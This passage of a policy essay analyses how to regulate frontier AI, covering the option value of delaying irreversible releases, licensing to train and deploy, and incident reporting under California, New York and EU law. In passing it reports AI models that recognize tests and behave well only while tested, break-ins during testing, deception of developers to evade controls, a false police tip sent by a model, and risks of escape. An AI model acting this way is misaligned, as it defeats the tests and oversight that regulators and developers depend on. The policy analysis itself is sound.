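A minimum standard increases care in either case, so it helps only if firms would otherwise take too little. In the model, firms take too little care when the legal standard is very uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives the example of genetic engineering, then a new technology. Frontier AI is in a similar position, since no court has ruled on what care a developer must take before releasing a model. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

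Kolstad and his coauthors also found that the regulatory minimum should normally be lower than the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes firms above it. But they suggest relying on regulation alone when no lawsuit over a harm could succeed, perhaps because the harm is so new that people only suspect it could be catastrophic.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts' errors make lawsuits unpredictable and discourage useful activity, so it can be worthwhile to give firms that meet a safety standard some protection from lawsuits. For frontier AI, complete protection would be a mistake, because a developer may know of a danger that the regulator overlooked and would no longer have a financial reason to deal with it.

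### The value of waiting to learn

Shavell's comparison leaves out timing. A regulator may not know today whether a model is dangerous but may expect to find out after some months of testing. Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, in an article on developing wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who weighs only the average forecast of costs and benefits will approve such projects too often, because the average doesn't reflect that the city can still build the road later if it waits, but can't easily reverse the decision once it has cut down the forest.

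Now suppose a developer can publish a model's weights immediately or after one period of testing. The model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it brings society benefits of 10 in each of two periods, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing it causes a loss of 150. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3 on average. If the test is perfect, waiting avoids the loss but gives up the first period's benefits, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, or 6 more than publishing now.

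| Can the developer reverse the release? | What the test catches | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | All dangerous models | 3 | 9 |
| Yes, which limits the loss to 15 | All dangerous models | 16.5 | 9 |
| No | Half of dangerous models | 3 | 1.5 |
| No | Nothing | 3 | 0 |

If the developer could withdraw the model in time to limit the loss to 15, releasing it now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 15 = 16.5, and the developer would have no reason to wait. If the release is irreversible but the test misses half of dangerous models, waiting is worth 9 − 0.05 × 150 = 1.5, and releasing now is again better. A developer that waited and learned nothing would lose 6 on average by releasing in the second period, so it would do best not to release at all, which is worth 0.

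The case for delay therefore depends on both irreversibility and learning. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, uncertainty about an irreversible step creates option value only if there is an opportunity to learn more.

The example gives a simple rule. Waiting is better than releasing now if

*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *d* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, *L* is the loss and *b* is one period's benefit from a safe model. The left side is the loss the test is expected to prevent, and the right side is the benefit the delay is expected to cost. With the numbers above, the test has to catch more than 60% of dangerous models. The rule assumes that the test never rejects a safe model, but some false alarms would be tolerable. A test that caught every dangerous model could wrongly reject almost two-thirds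 of safe ones and still be worth waiting for.

The rule also shows when to stop testing. Suppose a model passes a test that catches 90% of dangerous models. The chance that it is dangerous is then about 1.1%, so even a perfect second test would prevent an expected loss of only about 1.6. If each further period of delay still costs about 10, the developer should release the model.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) warns against confusing option value with the overall advantage of waiting. In the first row of the table, the option value is 9, the difference between waiting with the test and waiting without it. Option value is never negative, because nobody has to act on unhelpful information, but waiting can still be worse overall than taking an irreversible step now, even when there is more to learn.

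The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can also help without any learning if the world becomes better prepared. Companies could, for instance, use the time to fix security flaws that a new model might find. In the numerical example, such preparation would have to cut the loss from 150 to below 60 to justify the delay without a test.

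### Learning by releasing

Sometimes people can learn about a risk only by taking some of it. Fisher and Hanemann's example is an oil company that has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether the seabed holds oil. They accept that the need for information strengthens the case for some development now in such cases. But they think such cases are less common with environmental damage, which scientists can often study without building anything.

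AI developers can learn about a model's harms both by testing it in a laboratory and by observing its use. They can test in a laboratory whether a model will help design a virus, but they may not discover how it affects lonely teenagers until many teenagers use it. This favors a small trial, if it would be informative enough. A developer that ran the trial on its own servers could learn a great deal and still be able to withdraw the model. Publishing the weights would also produce information, but too late for the developer to reverse the decision.

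Economists have disagreed about whether the argument for waiting still holds when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how many people a developer admits to a trial. Some earlier work suggested that it often fails. In one example, a firm buys machinery now and hires workers after learning the price of its product. The prospect of better information can lead it to buy more machinery, even though it can't sell the machinery later. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the smallest first step isn't always the most flexible one. They argue that, once flexibility is measured properly, the exceptions are few and probably unimportant in practice. If a trial of an AI model with ten users would reveal too little, the most flexible size may be a few thousand.

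### Why a developer might not wait

The calculation so far is about what is best for society. Suppose the developer receives all the benefits but can lose at most 30 if the model proves dangerous. Releasing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15 to the developer, and waiting for the perfect test is worth 9. The developer will therefore release the model, although society would be better off if it waited. It would choose to wait only if it could lose more than 90.

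This gap between the developer's interest and society's is the economic argument for a public power to delay an irreversible step.

### Irreversible harm, catastrophe and unknown odds

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* applies option value to the regulation of irreversible harm. When regulators don't know how likely or how large such a harm is, they should be willing to pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. How much they should pay depends on what they expect to learn.

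The separate principle for catastrophes responds to bad decisions about rare disasters. People may neglect a very small chance of an enormous loss even when the expected loss is large. Politicians also have reason to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits after they leave office. Sunstein also considers cases where nobody can give a reliable probability.

Such cases matter for AI. Suppose experts in the example can say only that the chance of danger is between 1% and 20%. At 1%, releasing now is worth 18.3 on average and waiting for a perfect test is worth 9.9. At 20%, releasing now loses 14, while waiting is still worth 8. A regulator who chose the option with the better worst case would wait. Sunstein accepts this approach in some circumstances but not as a general rule, because precautions can have terrible worst cases of their own.

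### What delay can cost

The strongest objection to the argument for waiting is that delay can be irreversible too, as it is for patients who die before a treatment arrives. The calculation accounts for these deaths only if the benefit of 10 per period includes the value of those lives. If the true benefit were above about 16.7, releasing the model now would be better even if a perfect test were available.

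A delay could also let a less careful rival overtake a careful developer. In the example, waiting is better by 6 and the loss is 150, so the advantage of waiting would disappear if it raised the probability of a rival causing such a loss by more than four percentage points. Nobody can measure that change in probability well, and a developer in a race has a reason to exaggerate it.

The objection about rivals is weaker against delaying the publication of weights than against delaying other steps. Publishing gives competitors a free copy of the model, so a developer that wants to protect its lead has a good reason not to publish. The objection is stronger against delaying training, because a competitor could catch up during the pause. A rule that delayed every developer in a country would remove this problem among domestic competitors, but developers abroad could still catch up.

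Regulation can also be hard to undo. CGO's *Regulatory real options*, an essay from a Utah think tank, observes that governments rarely repeal rules. On this view, officials should wait to learn more before they regulate, just as a developer should before it publishes. But a delay that ends automatically after a few months is much easier to reverse than a permanent ban, and it gives officials time to learn whether they need a longer one.

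The objections are good reasons to reject a general policy of delaying powerful AI until someone proves it safe. The case for a limited delay still holds when a step is irreversible, testing is likely to reveal a serious danger, and waiting wouldn't greatly help a reckless rival. It is strongest for delaying the publication of a model's weights, because the developer can offer the model on its own servers in the meantime. Medical researchers could then use it during the tests, so patients would lose much less from the delay. There is less reason to delay hosted access, which the developer can withdraw, unless the model might cause deaths or escape control before anyone reacts.

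The greatest weakness in the case for delay is the quality of the tests. Nobody knows whether today's tests would catch 60% of dangerous models, and a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave well until the test ends. A delay may be worth more if developers and officials use it to build better tests.

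## Licensing and approval before training or release

A licensing authority decides whether to allow an activity before it begins, so it can act without first catching a violator. Even a developer that couldn't pay damages needs the authority's permission.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes a demanding form of licensing called approval regulation, in which the authority requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a firm may proceed. The two powers strengthen each other, because a firm that needs approval will run the tests the way the authority wants. Drug companies also earn most of their profit from new products, so even a rich company has reason to stay in good standing with the officials who will judge its next drug. AI developers are in a similar position, because none of them can ignore the risk of being refused approval for next year's model.

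### What would trigger the requirement

A developer has to know when it must apply for approval. The simplest trigger is computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The developer knows roughly what this number will be before the run starts, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies renting out the hardware could notice a large run that nobody had reported. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years, well below a threshold of 10^26.

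A capability trigger, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, tracks the danger more closely, but nobody can measure it until the model exists. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that researchers can use this loss to forecast how capable a model will be after that stage. But pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without crossing a limit on loss.

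A license requirement could also depend on how the model is used, so that a medical chatbot needs a license and a poetry generator doesn't. This works for a product with one purpose, but a frontier model can do both jobs, and someone who steals it would use it without a license.

The authority must also decide what counts as a new model. A drug is a particular molecule, but Carpenter and Ezell note that fine-tuning a model, or connecting it to other software, can change its risk. Officials could never keep up if every change needed new approval, but without any such requirement a developer could get a weak version approved and strengthen it afterwards. A workable compromise might be to require a new application when a change raises a dangerous capability by a stated amount, though the developer would then have to retest the model after each substantial change.

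### Permission to train, to use and to release

A license that covered only releases would have missed the 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests and in one case involved an unreleased research model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with each system helping to build its successor under less and less human oversight. Regulators might never see those systems. VandeHei and Allen (2026) cite reporting in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released.

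The table separates the permissions that an authority could require.

| Permission | What officials could examine | Main harm it could prevent | How they could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train | The training plan, the previous model's behavior, security for the weights | Creation of a model nobody can guard or control | Stop the run |
| To use internally | The trained model, before it gets access to company systems or research | Escape, sabotage, or AI development that outruns human oversight | Shut the model off, with inspectors on site to check |
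| To offer on the developer's servers | Test results, filters and monitoring | Misuse by customers | Shut down the service |
| To publish the weights | How the model behaves once someone removes its safeguards | Misuse that the developer can't monitor | No effective way |

Officials would know least about a model when deciding whether to allow its training, because it wouldn't exist yet. They could still refuse permission to a developer that had failed to secure its last model.

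The law must also specify what happens if officials miss their deadline. In merger review, companies may normally close the deal once the waiting period ends unless the government goes to court, but a drug company has to wait for the FDA's approval, however long that takes. Automatic approval might be tolerable for a model that officials can shut off later, but it would be a bad rule for publishing weights because a mistake would be permanent.

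### From the Senate framework to Amodei's plan

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A licensed company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents, and the body could audit it. The license would resemble a banking license more than drug approval, because officials would mainly judge the company's practices. In 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deployment or be fined at least $1 million a day.

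*Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, proposes treating high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer shows that it is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to its purpose and correctable. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose experts put the chance that a model is dangerous anywhere between 1% and 20%. The FTC would probably fail to show that injury was likely, so the release would go ahead. Malgieri and Pasquale's rule would probably stop it, because the developer would be unable to show that the model was safe.

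Their criteria suit software that screens job applicants, since a developer can measure its accuracy and check it for discrimination. The criteria are harder to apply to a frontier model, which has no single purpose and can be misused in many ways.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Qualified outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could work for the government or for private organizations that it authorized and inspected. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable.

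By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that went well beyond the June proposal. The technology analyst Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that officials could block a training run as well as a release. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever a frontier model began training or internal use, and outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories. Officials could also stop a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh describes the combination as close to a license to train.

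The plan also includes a 60- to 90-day wait before a significantly more capable model may help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

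In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Even the longer waits would do little good unless someone learned from them. They would be more useful if evaluators tested the new model in the meantime and officials could extend the wait if the results were bad.

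Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. For the systems it outlaws, the bill is equivalent to a licensing rule under which no one can qualify. A ban would work even if a dangerous model could fool every safety test, but it would depend heavily on its definitions. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. A licensing authority could correct an overly broad definition by approving harmless systems, whereas under a ban Congress might have to change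 the law.

### Drug approval and the cost of delay

Drug approval has prevented at least one disaster. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, and Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, kept asking for more evidence that the drug was safe. Doctors abroad then discovered that it caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

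Approval is also slow. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process. Clinical trials take up most of that, and the FDA aims to review a standard application in about a year. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the agency approved under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. By these figures, the old delays had done more harm than the extra mistakes.

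The comparison favors quick decisions, but it doesn't justify dropping approval. The faster reviews still required trials, and the worst outcome was a harmful drug that the FDA could take off the market. A single mistake with an AI model could cause the loss of far more than 56,000 years of life.

The FDA also has less influence after it approves a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments, or 31%. An AI authority should therefore be wary of approving a model because its developer promises to fix problems later. It could instead grant licenses that expire after a few months and renew them only if the developer has kept its promises.

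### Nuclear plants and early permission

American nuclear plants traditionally needed a permit to build and a separate license to operate, much as an AI developer might need permission to train a model and then to use it. A company that needs two approvals can spend its money after the first and then be refused the second. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but the local county refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the finished plant never operated commercially. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a combined license, which settles most safety questions before construction. Officials might likewise find it easier to object to a training plan than to a finished model that had cost billions of dollars.

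But early review can take years. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a combined license in March 2008 and got it in February 2012. NuScale submitted a design for a small reactor at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023, after spending more than $500 million on the application. If an AI license took as long as Vogtle's, the planned model would be obsolete before its developer could start training it.

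Delays in nuclear power have probably led to deaths too. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. If licensing stopped a safe reactor from replacing a coal plant, people kept breathing the coal plant's pollution. But licensing explains only part of the industry's slow growth, since much of the delay at Vogtle came from construction problems.

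Nuclear applicants can also estimate how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, then calculate how likely a combination of failures is to damage the reactor core. The American benchmark is about one such accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model escaping control. Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests that policymakers encourage developers to improve and revise their risk practices quickly, instead of imposing detailed rules or waiting for the field to mature. A licensing law could do this by letting the licensing authority set the tests and update them without a vote in Congress.

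Formal compliance can also conceal a known danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Critical safety problems persisted while everyone followed the procedures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and a software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

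Boeing had presented the plane as a new version of a model that the FAA first certified in 1967, so the review focused on what had changed. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the responsible FAA officials didn't know. The agency had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

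An AI authority could easily repeat these mistakes. Developers often describe a new model as an update, they know far more about it than officials do, and they would probably supply much of the evidence. Kierans and colleagues recommend the aviation industry's standards for flight software, which require extensive documentation and outside validation. They argue that these standards have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. But MCAS largely did what its designers had specified, and checking software against its specification can't reveal that the specification itself is dangerous.

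The FAA was also slow to act against a plane it had approved. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so. An AI law could reduce this reluctance by automatically suspending approval after a serious incident until someone other than the original reviewers had examined the incident.

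Once the FAA acted, the grounding worked. Airlines knew where all 387 planes were and kept them on the ground for about 20 months. The same approach would work for a hosted model but not for published weights.

The 737 MAX was a terrible failure in an otherwise impressive system. U.S. airlines went nearly 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one passenger. But much of that safety came from investigating earlier crashes, and an AI authority can't wait until after a catastrophe to learn what to test.

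### Whether tests can justify approval

AI developers often present their evidence that a model is safe as a structured argument called a safety case. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that these arguments often rely on. One is that a model that doesn't show a dangerous capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. The other is that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous capability appears.

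Testers may not be skilled enough to draw out an ability that a determined criminal would find, or they may test for the wrong thing. Carpenter and Ezell recall that officials' stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testing is also harder when models can recognize tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators now have to guess how such a model would act outside them.

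Rare failures are hard to find even if the model isn't hiding anything. Anthropic's July search found about one break-in for every 47,000 test runs. If a model misbehaved at that rate, a tester who ran it 1,000 times would have about a 2% chance of seeing a failure. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes three million clean runs, which is possible in a software test but not in a drug trial. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in real use, which may not hold if the model can recognize tests.

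A test is therefore better evidence for refusing a license than for granting one. If a model helps a tester design a dangerous virus, it has that capability, but the authority learns much less if the model doesn't help.

Licensing can be useful even without a test that proves a model is safe. The authority can require precautions for approval that inspectors can at least partly check, such as isolated hacking tests, secure weights and live monitoring. It could also refuse permission to publish weights until better tests exist.

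Developers now largely decide for themselves whether to train or release a model. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), most of their published safety policies use phrases such as "may consider" for significant steps like pausing development. It is also unclear who in each company makes the final decision or can veto it. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy. Outside testing also depends on the companies' cooperation, according to Axios. A licensing authority, by contrast, could refuse any application that did not provide full access.

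It would need many more people to use that access. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies in 2022. There are far fewer frontier AI companies to examine, but also far fewer experts qualified to examine them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices, which could help train such experts.

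### Capture by the largest developers

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks developers should be responsible for making their products safe. In September 2026 he described fears about AI as "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models can't. In 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, similarly warned that hasty AI regulation would entrench the largest technology companies and drive innovators abroad.

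Fixed costs favor large companies. If a license costs $50 million, a developer that spends $5 billion on a model pays an extra 1%, while a start-up with $20 million can't apply. But Amodei's plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh's companion piece, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), explains. A start-up that fine-tuned a small model for accountants would need no license. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones anyone can download and alter. That is a reason to base exemptions on what a model can do rather than the company's size.

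Supporters of regulation worry about capture too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to devise the rules. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October gives this concern some basis. It would have overridden so much state law that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than passing nothing. In November Amodei said that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas.

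Congress can look at who would gain from each clause of a licensing bill, since a developer's support for licensing isn't enough to judge the bill by. For example, the licensing authority should choose the testers, because a tester that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to approve the model. Smaller developers could pay lower fees or use a public testing service.

Political favoritism may be a greater danger than capture. The president could probably dismiss the head of a new licensing agency at will, as with FTC commissioners. An FTC chair who dislikes a developer can open an investigation, but a licensing official could stop its next model by doing nothing. Amodei's June proposal called for protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Published criteria, firm deadlines and quick court appeals would help, though judges might hesitate to overrule an agency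 that cited secret evidence about weapons.

### Foreign developers, open weights and resilience

An American license would not stop a laboratory in China from training a model and publishing its weights. Parekh relays Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers publish models of similar ability once they catch up, an American license can delay public access to a dangerous capability by about that long. A 60- to 90-day review fits within that lead, but a four-year review like Vogtle's would outlast it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may still be good to start with domestic rules, without waiting for an international agreement.

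Because controlling every developer is difficult, some critics would concentrate on defenses that work no matter who builds the model. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. In 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that policies restricting who can have powerful AI, including licensing, create single points of failure. If one laboratory's security fails, a society that relied on restricting access to the model has no other protection.

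Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whether the customer used a licensed American model, a stolen one or no AI at all. Similarly, a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whatever tools the attacker used. Neither measure requires predicting which models are dangerous.

Resilience is a much weaker answer to a lasting loss of human control, which might leave nobody able to organize the recovery. It also takes time to build, and the delay from licensing can provide some of that time. A 90-day delay could prevent many cyberattacks, because a software company can often fix a newly discovered flaw within weeks, but it would help much less with an engineered pandemic, which takes years to prepare for.

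## Duties set in advance and enforced afterwards

Most AI laws now in force set duties in advance, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident, and let officials punish a developer that neglects them. Under these laws, a developer doesn't need a license to release a model, but officials don't have to wait for an injury before they act.

### California, New York and the European Union

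California's S.B. 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

| | S.B. 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | Similar thresholds | Any general-purpose model. The strictest duties normally start at 10^25 operations |
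| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it. Publish a report with each new model | Much the same | Test the model, reduce its systemic risks and secure it |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay". A voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
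| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Enforcement so far | Apparently no penalties | Not yet in force | Apparently no fines or recalls |

S.B. 53 requires each large developer to write its own framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. This closes a gap in deception law, which is hard to use against a developer that promises nothing. But the developer chooses how much to promise, and it can weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

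A framework can also be too vague to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised, much as the judges in the LabMD case imagined experts arguing over "reasonable" security. But OpenAI wrote the framework itself, so it has less reason to complain that it wasn't told what to do.

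The bill New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. "Unreasonable risk" would have been hard to prove in court, but the ban would have given the state a legal basis for acting against a dangerous release.

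The EU's penalties are large enough to affect a developer's decisions. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. In the earlier example, a developer didn't buy a $300 million safeguard because it saved only $100 million a year in expected damages. If going without the safeguard also carried a 15% yearly chance of the maximum EU fine, buying it would save another $225 million a year in expected fines, and the developer would buy it. A $1 million penalty wouldn't change the decision, even if it were certain. Unlike damages for a catastrophe, the EU fine is small enough for the company to pay, and the Commission can impose it before anyone gets hurt.

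The Commission also learns about models early, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Commission can then demand documents and have its own experts test the model. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce it. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. "Serious and substantiated concern" is probably an easier standard to meet than the FTC's "likely", especially for a disaster with a 1% chance.

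These powers cover only the European market, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though in its guidelines the Commission expects developers to manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run. It is therefore debatable how much authority the Commission has over a model that never leaves the laboratory.

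### What a developer has to report

Incident reporting connects regulation set in advance with enforcement after the fact. The duty exists before anything goes wrong, and a report of a minor failure can help officials and other companies prevent a serious one. But the benefit depends heavily on which failures the law requires companies to report.

California's definition is narrow. It covers death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The 2026 break-ins probably didn't qualify. Nobody died, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic concluded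 that its models had been biased toward believing the internet was simulated.

The federal government's standards institute (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) have published a much broader definition, but following it is voluntary. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the resulting actions count as instructed, so they are not treated as the main cause of a control incident.

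The document also covers near misses, events that didn't become incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues for collecting them because many near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident reveals what failed once. One report of a test with an open internet connection might look like bad luck, but ten such reports from four laboratories would suggest that the usual way of isolating tests doesn't work.

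Deadlines need to be drafted as carefully as definitions. An Anthropic model sent its false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer recounts that the company detected it in late September and notified the department in early October. Police, by the same account, criticized a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, wouldn't have made the company look for the problem sooner, and it gives a careless company a reason not to look. A reporting law works better if it also requires monitoring.

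### From a White House demand to a promise of leniency

The White House first tried simply telling companies to report AI incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on October 9 that the demand followed Anthropic's disclosure of incidents involving government systems. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, called disclosure and repair a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

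*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But a task force can't create a legal duty just by announcing one. The duty would have to come from a statute or from a rule that an agency had authority to make. Refusing to report would probably not be an offense in itself, although a company could reasonably fear losing government contracts or being investigated.

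The task force's leaders then warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At a meeting on October 15, the group adopted its charter, which gives it until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. It put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building a system for laboratories to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

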